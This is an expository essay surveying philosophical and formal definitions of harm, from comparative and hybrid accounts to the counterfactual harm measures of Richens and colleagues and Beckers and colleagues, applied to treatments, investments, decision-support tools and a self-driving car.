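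Pitcovski argues that the comparativist's answer, that death deprives people of the life they would have had, also fails, though it looks much better. Suppose an army captures Joseph's town and demands one dead body by midnight, or it will torture everyone for life. The townspeople draw lots, Joseph loses, and they inject him with a poison that causes him terrible pain and then kills him. The comparativist has to say how bad his death was for him, apart from the pain before it. In the closest situation in which he doesn't die, someone else probably lost the draw. But then Joseph also escapes the pain, so the comparison counts the pain as part of the harm of his death. If we instead keep the injection and suppose that the poison failed to kill him, the army tortures him for the rest of his life, so his death comes out as good for him. Pitcovski concludes that we should ask which good and bad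 states an event *explains*. The example makes death a less decisive point in favor of comparativism, though it doesn't help a non-comparativist find a bad state for the dead to be in.

### A standard and a cause

*What Is Harming?* (2021) separates the "currency" of harm, which is what I interfere with when I harm you, from its "measure", which is how the harm relates to my action. Harman's list specifies the currency and the word "causes" specifies the measure, but either may contain an implicit comparison.

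She is open about the first. Her answer to what makes a state bad is that it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species. In the earlier paper she called a healthy bodily state a "point of comparison" and included a normal lifespan in it. So the list is a fixed threshold, the same for everyone, and anything below it counts as bad however the person got there. That is why it works for Owen, who can fall below the threshold even though he has no better alternative. It also explains the trouble with the genius, whose injury leaves her at the human average and therefore not below the threshold.

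Rabenberg considers giving each person her own threshold for each part of her well-being. The genius's threshold could then be higher. But if it is higher only because she used to be a genius, it is set by her earlier condition, and the non-comparativist has adopted a temporal baseline.

Richens and colleagues claim to show that any definition of harm based only on which outcomes occur must violate basic intuitions in some cases. A bare threshold is such a definition. Harman's account is not, because it also requires that the act caused the outcome. Her account still relies on a counterfactual, since she assumes that passing the but-for test is enough to make an act a cause. But the test is now only whether Owen's emotional problems would have existed if his mother had waited, not whether Owen would have been better off. The problems would not have existed, so his mother caused them, even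 though Owen would not have existed either.

This answers the charge that non-comparativists reintroduce a baseline without admitting it, but the same test implies that Owen's mother caused every cold he will ever catch, and that all parents harm their children by having them. Harman accepts this and says that the benefits of an ordinary life justify the harm. Hanser had earlier denied that a mother is responsible for a medical condition that affects any child she conceives. Harman replies that a factor outside our control can still give us a reason not to act, if it means that acting would turn out badly. That is true, but having a reason not to act does not show that acting would harm someone.

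Rabenberg presses the objection with an example in which your right arm has been torn off and a clumsy sorcerer gives you a new one that hurts when you raise it. Without the spell there would be no aching arm, so he caused a bad state and, on Harman's account, harmed you. Harman replies to some cases of this sort that a benefactor who only reduces an existing problem puts you in no new bad state, but that reply doesn't apply here because the arm is new. She could call it a justified harm, like surgery. It is more natural to say that the sorcerer did no harm because you would otherwise have had no arm, and this explanation relies on comparing how well off you are with how well off you would have been. In *Harm and causation*, Northcott (2015) starts from the idea that harm is being caused to be worse off, applies recent theories of causation to it, and arrives back at a counterfactual account.

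### Worse off than before

The temporal baseline, which some writers call *historical*, has the opposite strengths. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version that requires the event to cause the decline. The thief therefore harms Dina, and the brain injury harms the genius. The view fails for anyone who starts life badly off. In Unruh's example, Dylan has never been better off, because he was born with a painful condition caused by a medicine his mother took before she became pregnant.

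It also has trouble with delays. Suppose a man with a cold will recover today unless someone turns up the heating. Someone does, and he stays ill another day without getting worse. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that he *is* worse off than before, because his chances of recovery have fallen. Rabenberg answers that someone who is as well off as possible has no chance of improving, so chances of improvement cannot be part of well-being. The suggestion would also make every prevented benefit a harm. But if turning up the heating stops a pill from giving a healthy man a bodybuilder's physique, it has not harmed his health.

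On Thomson's own account, you harm someone if you cause him to be in one state and, by the same means, prevent him from being in a better one. Suppose a villain throws acid in a man's eyes, and a bystander neutralises it in time to save part of his sight. Both caused his dim vision, but only the villain prevented him from having good vision. Rabenberg's counterexample is a dying patient who can take either of two pills. The first would leave her paraplegic but able to move a paralysed little finger freely and without pain. The second would cure her completely, apart from leaving the finger slightly sore. Giving her the second pill causes the soreness and prevents her from having a painless finger, so on Thomson's account it harms her.

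Rabenberg's own proposal is that a person suffers harm if and only if she gets worse in some respect, or something prevents her from improving and leaves her badly off in that respect. This distinguishes the man with the cold from the would-be bodybuilder, but only by using a threshold for being badly off. It also seems not to count Dylan as harmed, because he has not got worse and nothing need have stopped him from recovering.

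Unruh's *hybrid account* is simpler and includes him. A person suffers harm if and only if either she is in a state of ill-being or her well-being is lower than it was before. The first clause covers Dylan and the second covers the genius. Owen's life as a whole is above the neutral level, so he qualifies only because Unruh counts harms in particular respects. One state can be both a harm and a benefit. If a potion reduces Cinderella's toothache without ending it, she is still in a harmed state, but a better one than before. If someone stops Bob from buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket, he misses a benefit but suffers no harm, unlike Dina, who already had the money.

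Carlson, Johansson and Risberg objected with the case of a pill that raises Cesar's well-being from 0 to 10 for a while and then leaves him at 1. He ends up worse off than at the peak, so he counts as suffering harm, although the pill only benefited him. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, replies that the drop is a harm but the pill didn't cause it, because the pill merely wore off, as a painkiller does. She compares it with a second pill that brings someone down to 1 who would otherwise have stayed at 10. In her view, only the second pill does harm, even though the levels are 0, 10 and 1 in both cases. She adds that in deciding whether to take the first pill, Cesar should compare the final 1 with the original 0, not with the 10.

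That reply is right about the pill, but the temporal baseline then no longer relies on actual facts alone. To know which earlier moment to use, Cesar has to know what the pill does and what would have happened without it. Carlson and his co-authors also object that the hybrid account cannot count death as a harm. Unruh offers three replies: death prevents benefits, it takes away the prospect of a longer life, or it belongs on the list of bad states. Honma, in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* ("A Critical Examination of the Hybrid Account of Harm"), argues that Unruh's defence fails, and adds that the two clauses do not amount to a single explanation of harm and leave some cases indeterminate. Unruh responds to the objection about unity by saying that both clauses describe an adverse effect on someone's actual welfare.

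Under the hybrid account, Owen's emotional problems are a harm that he suffers, but Unruh deliberately leaves open what it takes for someone to have inflicted it. His mother inflicted it according to Harman's but-for test, but not according to Zhou's view, since conceiving him cannot have made him worse off than he was before.

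## Harm from a default action: two treatments with equal survival

Philosophers usually test a definition of harm by applying it to an act whose outcome is already known, but a program that recommends treatments must have a number for the harm of each option before anyone acts. Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula that produces such numbers. They introduced it with two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who have it.

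Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, whose disease runs its usual course. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. An algorithm that compares treatments only by survival rate would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have survived untreated. They cite no evidence that doctors do this, but the preference is easy to understand.

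### Where 0 and 0.1 come from

In their model, three traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Independently of that, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who gets treatment 1 lives if she is robust or not resistant. A patient who gets treatment 2 lives if she is not allergic, whether or not she is robust.

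Here, a treatment harms a patient if she dies after receiving it but would have lived untreated. Only patients who are not robust die after treatment 1, and they would also have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both allergic and robust. The probability of being both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected harm is 10 patients in every 100.

That multiplication is valid only if the allergy is equally common among robust and non-robust patients, which the description of the treatments doesn't specify. If the genes that protect people from the disease also cause the allergy, all 20 allergic patients in every 100 might be robust, and the harm would be 0.2. If the disease would have killed all 20 anyway, the harm would be 0. A trial would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it in every case, so its results could limit the possible values but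 not determine which is correct.

The zero harm for treatment 1 also depends on the assumption that the treatment either cures each patient or does nothing to them. A trial in which 80% of patients survive does not establish this.

### The formula

For outcomes that one can list, the definition is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_d = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the agent took, y is the outcome, and x is the context, the facts that the action could not change, such as the patient's medical history. The default action is d, the causal model is M, and U is the patient's utility. Y_d is the outcome she would have had under the default action, y′ is each possible value of Y_d, and Σ sums the results over those values. Computing the probability takes the same three steps as in Leila's case.

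The "max" replaces negative differences with 0, so possibilities in which the default would have been worse for her add nothing to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. If a patient dies after treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but under the independence assumption her death is no evidence about whether she was robust. There is a 0.5 chance that she would have lived untreated, so the harm to her is 0.5. A patient who survives suffers no harm, so the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5, which is again 0.1.

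Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility minus that of the default action always equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 because it saves the 60% of non-robust patients who are not resistant. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 because it saves the 80% of non-robust patients who are not allergic. Subtracting the harms gives 0.3 for both, which is the improvement from 50% to 80% survival. For every 100 patients treated, treatment 2 saves ten more than treatment 1 from dying of the disease, but kills ten who would have lived. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments.

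To make an agent take the difference into account, they replace U with the *harm-penalised utility*, V = U − λh, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses treatment 1. In general, such an agent accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

The penalty can also lead to more deaths. If treatment 2 is the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 withholds it, because its benefit is only four times its harm. Then 50 patients in every 100 die instead of 20.

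### A sure gain of $10

Investors who worry about losses usually penalise risk rather than harm. A standard method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Richens and colleagues compare this with their own method in an example where Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

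An assistant that simply maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant scores the clever trade at 110 − 10,000λ, where λ is now the penalty on variance. Cancelling scores 80. Multiplying the investment by the best number for that λ scores 1/(4λ), unless λ is so small that the multiplier reaches its limit of 20. When λ is 0.003, the trade scores 80 and multiplying scores about 83. When λ is 0.004, the trade scores 70 and cancelling scores highest, at 80. At every λ, one of the other options beats the trade, so the assistant never takes it, although the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did.

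The variance penalty treats market swings as if the assistant had caused them, which makes cancelling attractive. But the result also depends on the available options. If the assistant could only make the trade or leave the investment alone, it would take the $10 however risk-averse it was, because both options have the same variance.

A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone scores the trade at 110 for every λ, since the trade never makes Alice worse off. Multiplying the investment by 20 harms her only when the return is negative, and the expected harm is about $158. That option scores 2,000 − 158λ, so the assistant takes the trade's sure $10 only if λ is above about 12. At lower values of λ, it multiplies the investment by 20, as the assistant that ignored harm did.

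### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to real data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model, fitted by other researchers to randomised trial results, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero. With no penalty for harm, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 it was 17.3 mg. They also compared doses below the optimum and found one, lower than 17.3 mg, that cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect.

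The harm was small to begin with, which these percentages do not show. Under the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Roughly 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse on the drug than without it. This helps explain why a penalty as large as 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg. The utility also counts only symptoms, so side effects, which most doctors would think of first, do not count as harm.

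The model also assumes that the random influences on a patient are the same whatever dose she takes, so most of them cancel out in the difference between the two outcomes. If the influences differed from dose to dose, the model could predict the same trial results, but the calculated harm would be larger.

### What a harm-averse agent must be told

Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent without a causal model, for example on feedback from patients and doctors, cannot produce the same caution in every environment. They call an objective *factual* if its score depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, there is some change in the environment after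 which an agent maximising it may take a strictly harmful action. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and none of these actions may have a worst outcome that is better than another's best.

The proof uses environments that produce the same data. Suppose treatments A and B both have 80% survival, and half of the untreated patients die. In the first environment, everyone who dies after A would have lived untreated. In the second, everyone who dies after A would have died anyway. In both, half of those who die after B would have lived untreated. The harm of A is therefore 0.2 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the harm of B is 0.1 in both.

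A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both environments. An agent that follows it causes needless harm in the first environment if the objective favours A, and in the second if it favours B. If the treatments tie, the agent may pick either, so it can still cause needless harm. Retraining does not help, because the new data would also be the same in both environments.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm-penalised utility never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment. But their proof assumes that the agent calculates harm with the correct causal model of its environment. An agent that uses the first model in the second environment will avoid the harmless A and choose B, which is the same mistake that the theorem shows can result from factual objectives. To avoid it, the agent needs to know how the same patient's outcomes under different actions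 are related, and no data can show whether the patients who die under A would have lived without it.

Such knowledge might come from biology, if researchers understand what causes the allergy, or from a simulator, where one can rerun the same conditions with a different action. Otherwise, one has to assume it. Richens and colleagues concede that designers are unlikely to know the true model in complex settings, and suggest using an upper limit on the harm instead. The theorem proves only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. It is a good argument against trusting a factual objective everywhere, but it doesn't show that an agent with a guessed causal model would do better.

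Some comparisons with what would have happened need no such model. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who can release an arrested person or impose something harsher, such as supervision. The judge harms the public if she releases someone who commits a crime but would not have done so under supervision. Counting such cases requires knowing both outcomes for the same person, so we cannot determine the number from data. She harms the arrestee if she imposes supervision on someone who would have committed no crime if released. That harm depends on only one unobserved outcome, and we can learn its average from data. Whether we can measure a harm therefore depends partly on how we define it.

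*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that outsiders can use an AI system's behaviour to infer only approximately how much harm the system believes its decisions cause compared with a default.

### Choosing the default

The formula also needs a default action. Richens and colleagues say that this action need not be "do nothing", and illustrate the point with variations on the two treatments. Every patient in the table has died, and the amounts of harm follow from the three traits in the researchers' model.

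| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, though guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

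The negligent doctor and the bystander did the same thing, and both patients died of the disease. The only difference is that the doctor had a duty to treat. That duty makes treatment 1 the relevant comparison, and treatment 1 would have saved the doctor's patient with probability 0.6, since a patient who dies untreated was not robust. Richens and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the golf clubs case. A friend who keeps his clubs does no harm because the default is to keep them, but a shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs that the customer has paid for does harm because the default is to hand them over.

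The default can differ from what the agent ought to have done, as in the case of the doctor who followed guidelines and gave treatment 2. If treatment 2 is the default, the harm is zero, because the actual action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues prefer no treatment as the default here, because the question seems to be about the drug rather than the doctor's conduct. They give no general rule for choosing a default and leave the choice to whoever uses the formula, just as a medical researcher has to decide what to compare a drug with. They regard this freedom as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues disagree, and measure harm from a default level of utility instead.

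Readers can interpret a measurement of harm only if they know which default action was used as the baseline. A researcher who reports that a drug works better than a placebo has stated the baseline, but a doctor or an AI company that reports "no harm" may not have. Because the formula measures harm relative to the default action, whoever chooses the default also chooses an action that the formula will never count as harmful. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not make the default harmless in any other sense.

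In disputed cases, the whole disagreement is often about which default to choose. Someone who thinks that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs will choose a different default from someone who thinks Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, so each will get the verdict they already held from the same formula.

### Tools that narrow an expert's options

When a tool helps an expert, a natural default is to let the expert work alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a *prediction set*, and require her to choose from it. Removing tempting wrong answers can make her more accurate on average. But if the shortlist omits the right answer, she has to choose a wrong one, even if she would have found the right one alone.

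To apply the original formula, one would have to deploy the tool, which risks causing the harm one wants to measure, and then ask how each expert would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues reverse the comparison by starting with experts working alone and asking how often a correct answer would have become wrong with the tool.

That is still a question about what would have happened to the same expert, so they have to assume that shortening a list never turns a success into a failure as long as the right answer stays on it. The tool then does harm exactly when the expert is right on her own and the list omits the right answer, and anyone with records of unaided experts can count those cases. No experiment can verify this assumption, since it concerns individual experts. A weaker version, that shorter lists do not lower the *average* success rate, is testable, but it gives only a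 range for the harm, which they found was often wide.

The tests used images with added noise, and included 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Every tool that shortened the list caused some harm. The method usually kept harm below a chosen limit, but when that limit was 1%, the settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded it. All wrong answers counted equally, so these figures measure lost accuracy, not what a mistaken diagnosis would do to a patient.

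*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. A trial could refute this assumption by showing that people did better when the model was wrong.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by asking the expert to write down her own list of possible answers first. The AI system then removes some answers and adds others. Harm occurs when the expert's list contains the right answer and the final list does not, and the designer sets a limit on how often this may happen. Both lists exist for every case, so there is no need for a causal model or a guess at what the expert would have proposed.

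One experiment combined lists of diagnoses for synthetic patients with OpenAI's GPT-5. A single "human" diagnosis was right 71% of the time. The final lists averaged 1.59 diagnoses and contained the right one 91% of the time, with the system allowed to drop a correct human diagnosis in at most 2% of cases. The "human" diagnoses came from the dataset's own ranking of likely conditions, so the experiment did not test how doctors would respond.

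Doctors may write different lists if they know an AI system will revise them. One version of Noorani and colleagues' method adjusts as people's habits change, but it still measures harm against whatever list the person now writes. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to repeated exchanges, in which the AI system's earlier answers influence the person's later ones. By the second round, the baseline is no longer what the person would have thought alone. If the system talks a doctor out of the right diagnosis in the first round, comparing the result with her second list will not reveal the harm.

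### Starting from current practice

Several recent methods limit harm instead of subtracting a penalty for it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) caps the share of people who do worse under a treatment rule than they would untreated. According to the paper, treating a random 5% of people would meet a 5% limit but be nearly useless, so a good rule must also be designed to help people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with any alternative that does worse on average, rather than with a single default.

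In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) use current practice as the default because health services usually change existing policies rather than start from nothing. They look for changes that improve average outcomes while keeping the worst possible harm below a limit.

In one of their numerical examples, 15% of the first group respond to their current treatment, and 65% would respond to the best one. In the second group the figures are 55% and 95%. The average gain is larger in the first group, at 50 percentage points against 40. But switching could harm as many as 15% of the first group, if everyone who now responds stopped responding. In the second group it could harm at most 5%, because only 5% would fail to respond to the best one. Dividing gain by worst-case harm gives 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second group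 should switch first.

Scauda and colleagues then reanalysed data on 987 patients from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with ten treatment arms. The order in which groups should switch depended on how they assumed each patient's responses to different drugs were related. They could not determine this relationship from the trial data. They present the analysis as an illustration, not as clinical advice.

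Under their default, doing nothing new also counts as harmless. If the second group stays on its current treatment, 40 fewer patients in every 100 will respond than could have, but no patient will count as harmed.

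## Harm from a default utility: the car that steers into a fence

A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver who isn't watching the road needs 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The software therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, who is mildly injured. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary one, and both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. The driver says the car harmed him and that, with a warning, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

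Beckers and colleagues use this case to introduce their definition of harm. They set a *default utility* instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. They then ask whether the act was an actual cause of an outcome below that level.

### Holding facts fixed

Their definition of an actual cause always involves a contrast. One act rather than another caused one outcome rather than another if and only if three conditions hold:

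1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of facts, possibly empty, such that if we hold them as they actually were and switch to the other act, the other outcome follows.
3. No smaller part of the act meets the first two conditions by itself.

The "facts" are the actual values of variables in the causal model. The third condition matters only when the supposed cause combines several events.

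Take Batman's heart attack, which a cannonball follows a moment later. Let H stand for the heart attack, S for his heart stopping, C for the ball hitting him, K for the ball killing him, and D for his death. Each is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The equations are:

- S := H
- K := 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, and otherwise 0
- D := 1 if S = 1 or K = 1, and otherwise 0

In the actual case, H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we change only H to 0, S becomes 0, K becomes 1 and Batman still dies, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But K was actually 0, because the ball hit a man who was already dead. If we hold K at 0 and change H to 0, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

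This result depends on having K in the model. With only H, C and D, we can hold fixed only the fact that the ball hit him, and then he dies with or without the heart attack. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that they could not even state the dispute without a model. But the definition may not need structural equations. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend its key features to any model that defines counterfactuals, including models that allow backtracking.

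### Harm and strict harm

On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, an act *harms* a person if and only if:

1. her outcome has a lower utility than the default; and
2. the act, rather than some alternative in the model, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The act *strictly harms* her if, in addition, that alternative would not have left her even worse off with nothing held fixed.

If Batman's default is being alive, the heart attack harms him. It strictly harms him because he would also have been dead without it, and so no worse off. Mara's theft strictly harms Bob for the same reason, if we hold fixed that Nick never robbed him. Knight strictly harms Phil as long as the model includes the option of leaving Phil alone, even though Knight would not have taken that option, because any alternative in the model counts.

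The golf clubs case gets a different verdict because of its default. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set his default at the utility of having none, and his outcome does not fall below it. They give no general method for choosing defaults.

Without the second condition, any act that causes an outcome below the default would count as harm. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, and the alternative is death. A successful operation leaves her below the default of good health, but it would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed her. Under the second condition, the operation doesn't count as harm, because no alternative would have been better for her.

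Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 if the driver is unhurt, 0.5 if he is mildly injured by hitting the fence, and 0 if he is severely injured in a collision. The default utility is 1. In the manufacturer's model, the software can either steer into the fence or do nothing.

| What the software does | Facts held fixed | Driver's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (actual) | None | 0.5 |
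| Does nothing | None | 0 |
| Does nothing | The car did not hit the stationary car | 1 |
| Alerts the driver | None | 1, if he is right about his driving |

The driver's utility of 0.5 is below the default. If we hold fixed that there was no collision, his utility would have been 1 had the software done nothing, so steering into the fence harmed him. But if we don't hold that fixed, doing nothing would have left him with a utility of 0, so the car did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

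The driver's model has a third option, alerting him. If he would have avoided both the fence and the stationary car, then alerting him would have given him a utility of 1, so the car strictly harmed him by steering into the fence. The crash, the injury and the default are the same in both models, which differ only in their list of options.

The third option, alerting the driver, changes the verdict only if he would have avoided the collision. If he needed the full 10 seconds, the collision would have happened despite an alert, and there is still no strict harm. Beckers and colleagues don't claim to settle this. They say the definition identifies what the disagreement is about. This is useful because an engineer can investigate whether the software could have issued an alert and how drivers respond to one.

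Because one suitable alternative is enough, adding options to a model can create a verdict of harm or strict harm but cannot remove one. Anyone who wants to deny harm therefore has a reason to include few options. In another of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only other option is to let Betty drown, Veronica does no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the verdict depends on whether Betty's default is to be rescued unhurt or merely to survive.

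### The allergic patient and the drowning soldier

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because an agent who takes the default action can never count as doing harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient dies of a very rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. A default utility avoids this problem because the utility of the patient's death can be below the default even if the prescription was proper.

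Richens and colleagues give the same answer as they did for the doctor who followed guidelines and gave treatment 2. They say the question is about the drug, so the default should be no treatment, which makes the harm positive. This is a good answer for someone who knows which question she is asking, but it is less helpful for an automated system whose designers have made the guidelines its permanent default, because that system would record no harm from any reaction to a recommended drug.

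They also argue that default utilities create a worse exemption, because no act can harm a person who ends up at or above the default. Suppose a thief takes money from a man's credit card, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him the same amount. If the default is the sum he started with, he ends up at the default, so under this definition the thief did not harm him. To count the whole theft as harm, we would have to set the default at his starting sum plus the gift. That figure rises with the amount stolen, so nobody could set it in advance.

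In their strongest counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river. His officer could swim out to him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so the officer does not seem to have harmed him.

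The definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The first sharpshooter never fired, so we may hold that fact fixed. If the officer then attempts the rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer's choice is therefore an actual cause of the death. With a lower default, the officer would not count as harming the soldier, but neither would the second sharpshooter, because both caused the same outcome. Strict harm doesn't help either. With nothing held fixed, a rescue attempt would have left the soldier dead, which is no worse than what happened, so the officer strictly harmed him.

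In the equations that Richens and colleagues give for this case, a soldier whom nobody rescues dies whether or not anyone shoots, so the second sharpshooter is not an actual cause of the death and does no harm. Adding a separate variable for drowning, which plays the same role as K in Batman's case, corrects this flaw. If we hold fixed that the soldier did not drown and remove the shot, he lives. But the officer still counts as harming him, so the objection still stands.

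It is hard to see how Beckers and colleagues could exclude the officer without losing their solution for Batman. In both cases we hold fixed something that would have changed. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed Batman, and after a rescue attempt, the first sharpshooter would have fired. They even endorse a similar verdict in a case where someone must choose which of two children will live. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second, both children live. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the choice strictly harms the person who had to make it, although she could never have saved both.

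Richens and colleagues reach the intuitive verdict for both Batman and the soldier, but only by letting the modeller decide which causal routes from act to outcome to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller an extra way to tailor the results, and ask for a principled method for choosing the routes.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) turn the definition into a measure of how much harm an act does. An expanded version, completed after Halpern's death in February 2026, repeats their objections to default actions and adds new ones, but does not discuss the soldier.

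### How much harm

To measure the harm, Beckers and colleagues take the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, and subtract the actual utility. If several alternatives would have been better, they use the one that gives the largest difference. If none would have been better, the harm is 0.

Suppose a meal costs $100 and the customary tip is 20%. Let the waiter's utility be the tip divided by 100, with a default of 0.2. If a diner has only $5 in cash and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because the waiter could not have got more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, she maximises the waiter's utility by leaving all of it, but any tip of $20 or more reduces the harm to 0.

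This measure and the formula of Richens and colleagues give different results for the two treatments with equal survival. The formula gives no harm from treatment 1 and harm to 10% of patients from treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and get 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. For treatment 1, they count the patients who die but would have survived on treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the effects of the two treatments are independent. For treatment 2, they count every patient it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment preempted the disease.

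Richens and colleagues object that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for her. Doctors would usually say treatment 1 was less *effective* for those 16%, not that it harmed them. The percentage harmed also depends on which treatments the model includes. If someone invented a third treatment that cured everyone, treatment 1 would count as harming all 20% of patients who die after it, even though its effects hadn't changed.

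In reply, Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which they say would make giving no treatment preferable to treatment 2. That is true for someone who cares only about minimising harm, but the harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues withholds treatment 2 only if its penalty factor λ is above 3. The objection does show that the harm figure Richens and colleagues use is a poor guide on its own. If the default is instead that the patient is cured, then under the same independence assumptions, giving no treatment harms 46% of patients, which is the half who die untreated minus the 8% of that half whom neither treatment would have saved.

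*Quantifying Harm* omits the extra condition for strict harm on the grounds that it rarely matters, but it does matter for the car. In the two-option model, steering into the fence causes harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing would give the driver a utility of 0 instead of the 0.5 he would get from hitting the fence, so its harm is also 0.5. Under this measure, the choice that leads to a mild injury is therefore as harmful as the one that leads to a severe injury. If the fence injury had a utility of 0.4, steering into the fence would be more harmful than doing nothing, at 0.6 against 0.4. Restoring the condition fixes this by reducing the harm from steering into the fence to 0. Beckers and colleagues mention this stricter measure as an option but do not develop it.

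They also drop the assumption that harm and benefit must be symmetric, and allow a neutral range between them. If the neutral range for a birthday present is $15 to $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and one within the range does neither.

### Adding up across risks and people

When the outcome is uncertain, the obvious measure is expected harm, and the best choice can then depend on the default. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely or, with a small probability, kills her. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm. If the default is 0.5 because she has grown used to life on the drug, the drug has the lower expected harm, since it does none and surgery always carries some risk of death.

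Beckers and colleagues think that people often don't weigh risks by their actual probabilities. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Death is so bad that expected utility favours the slower speed, yet most people prefer a driverless car that travels at the limit, even when they know the figures. To allow for this, they replace each probability p with a weight w(p):

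weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of the situation) × harm in that situation

If w treats a probability of one in two million as zero, driving at the limit does no harm and driving slowly just takes a little longer. People give other risks too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Richens and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically. Predicting what buyers will tolerate is also different from deciding what a manufacturer may do, and a weight of zero leaves real deaths out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers will have to consider both what people's weights are and what the weights should be.

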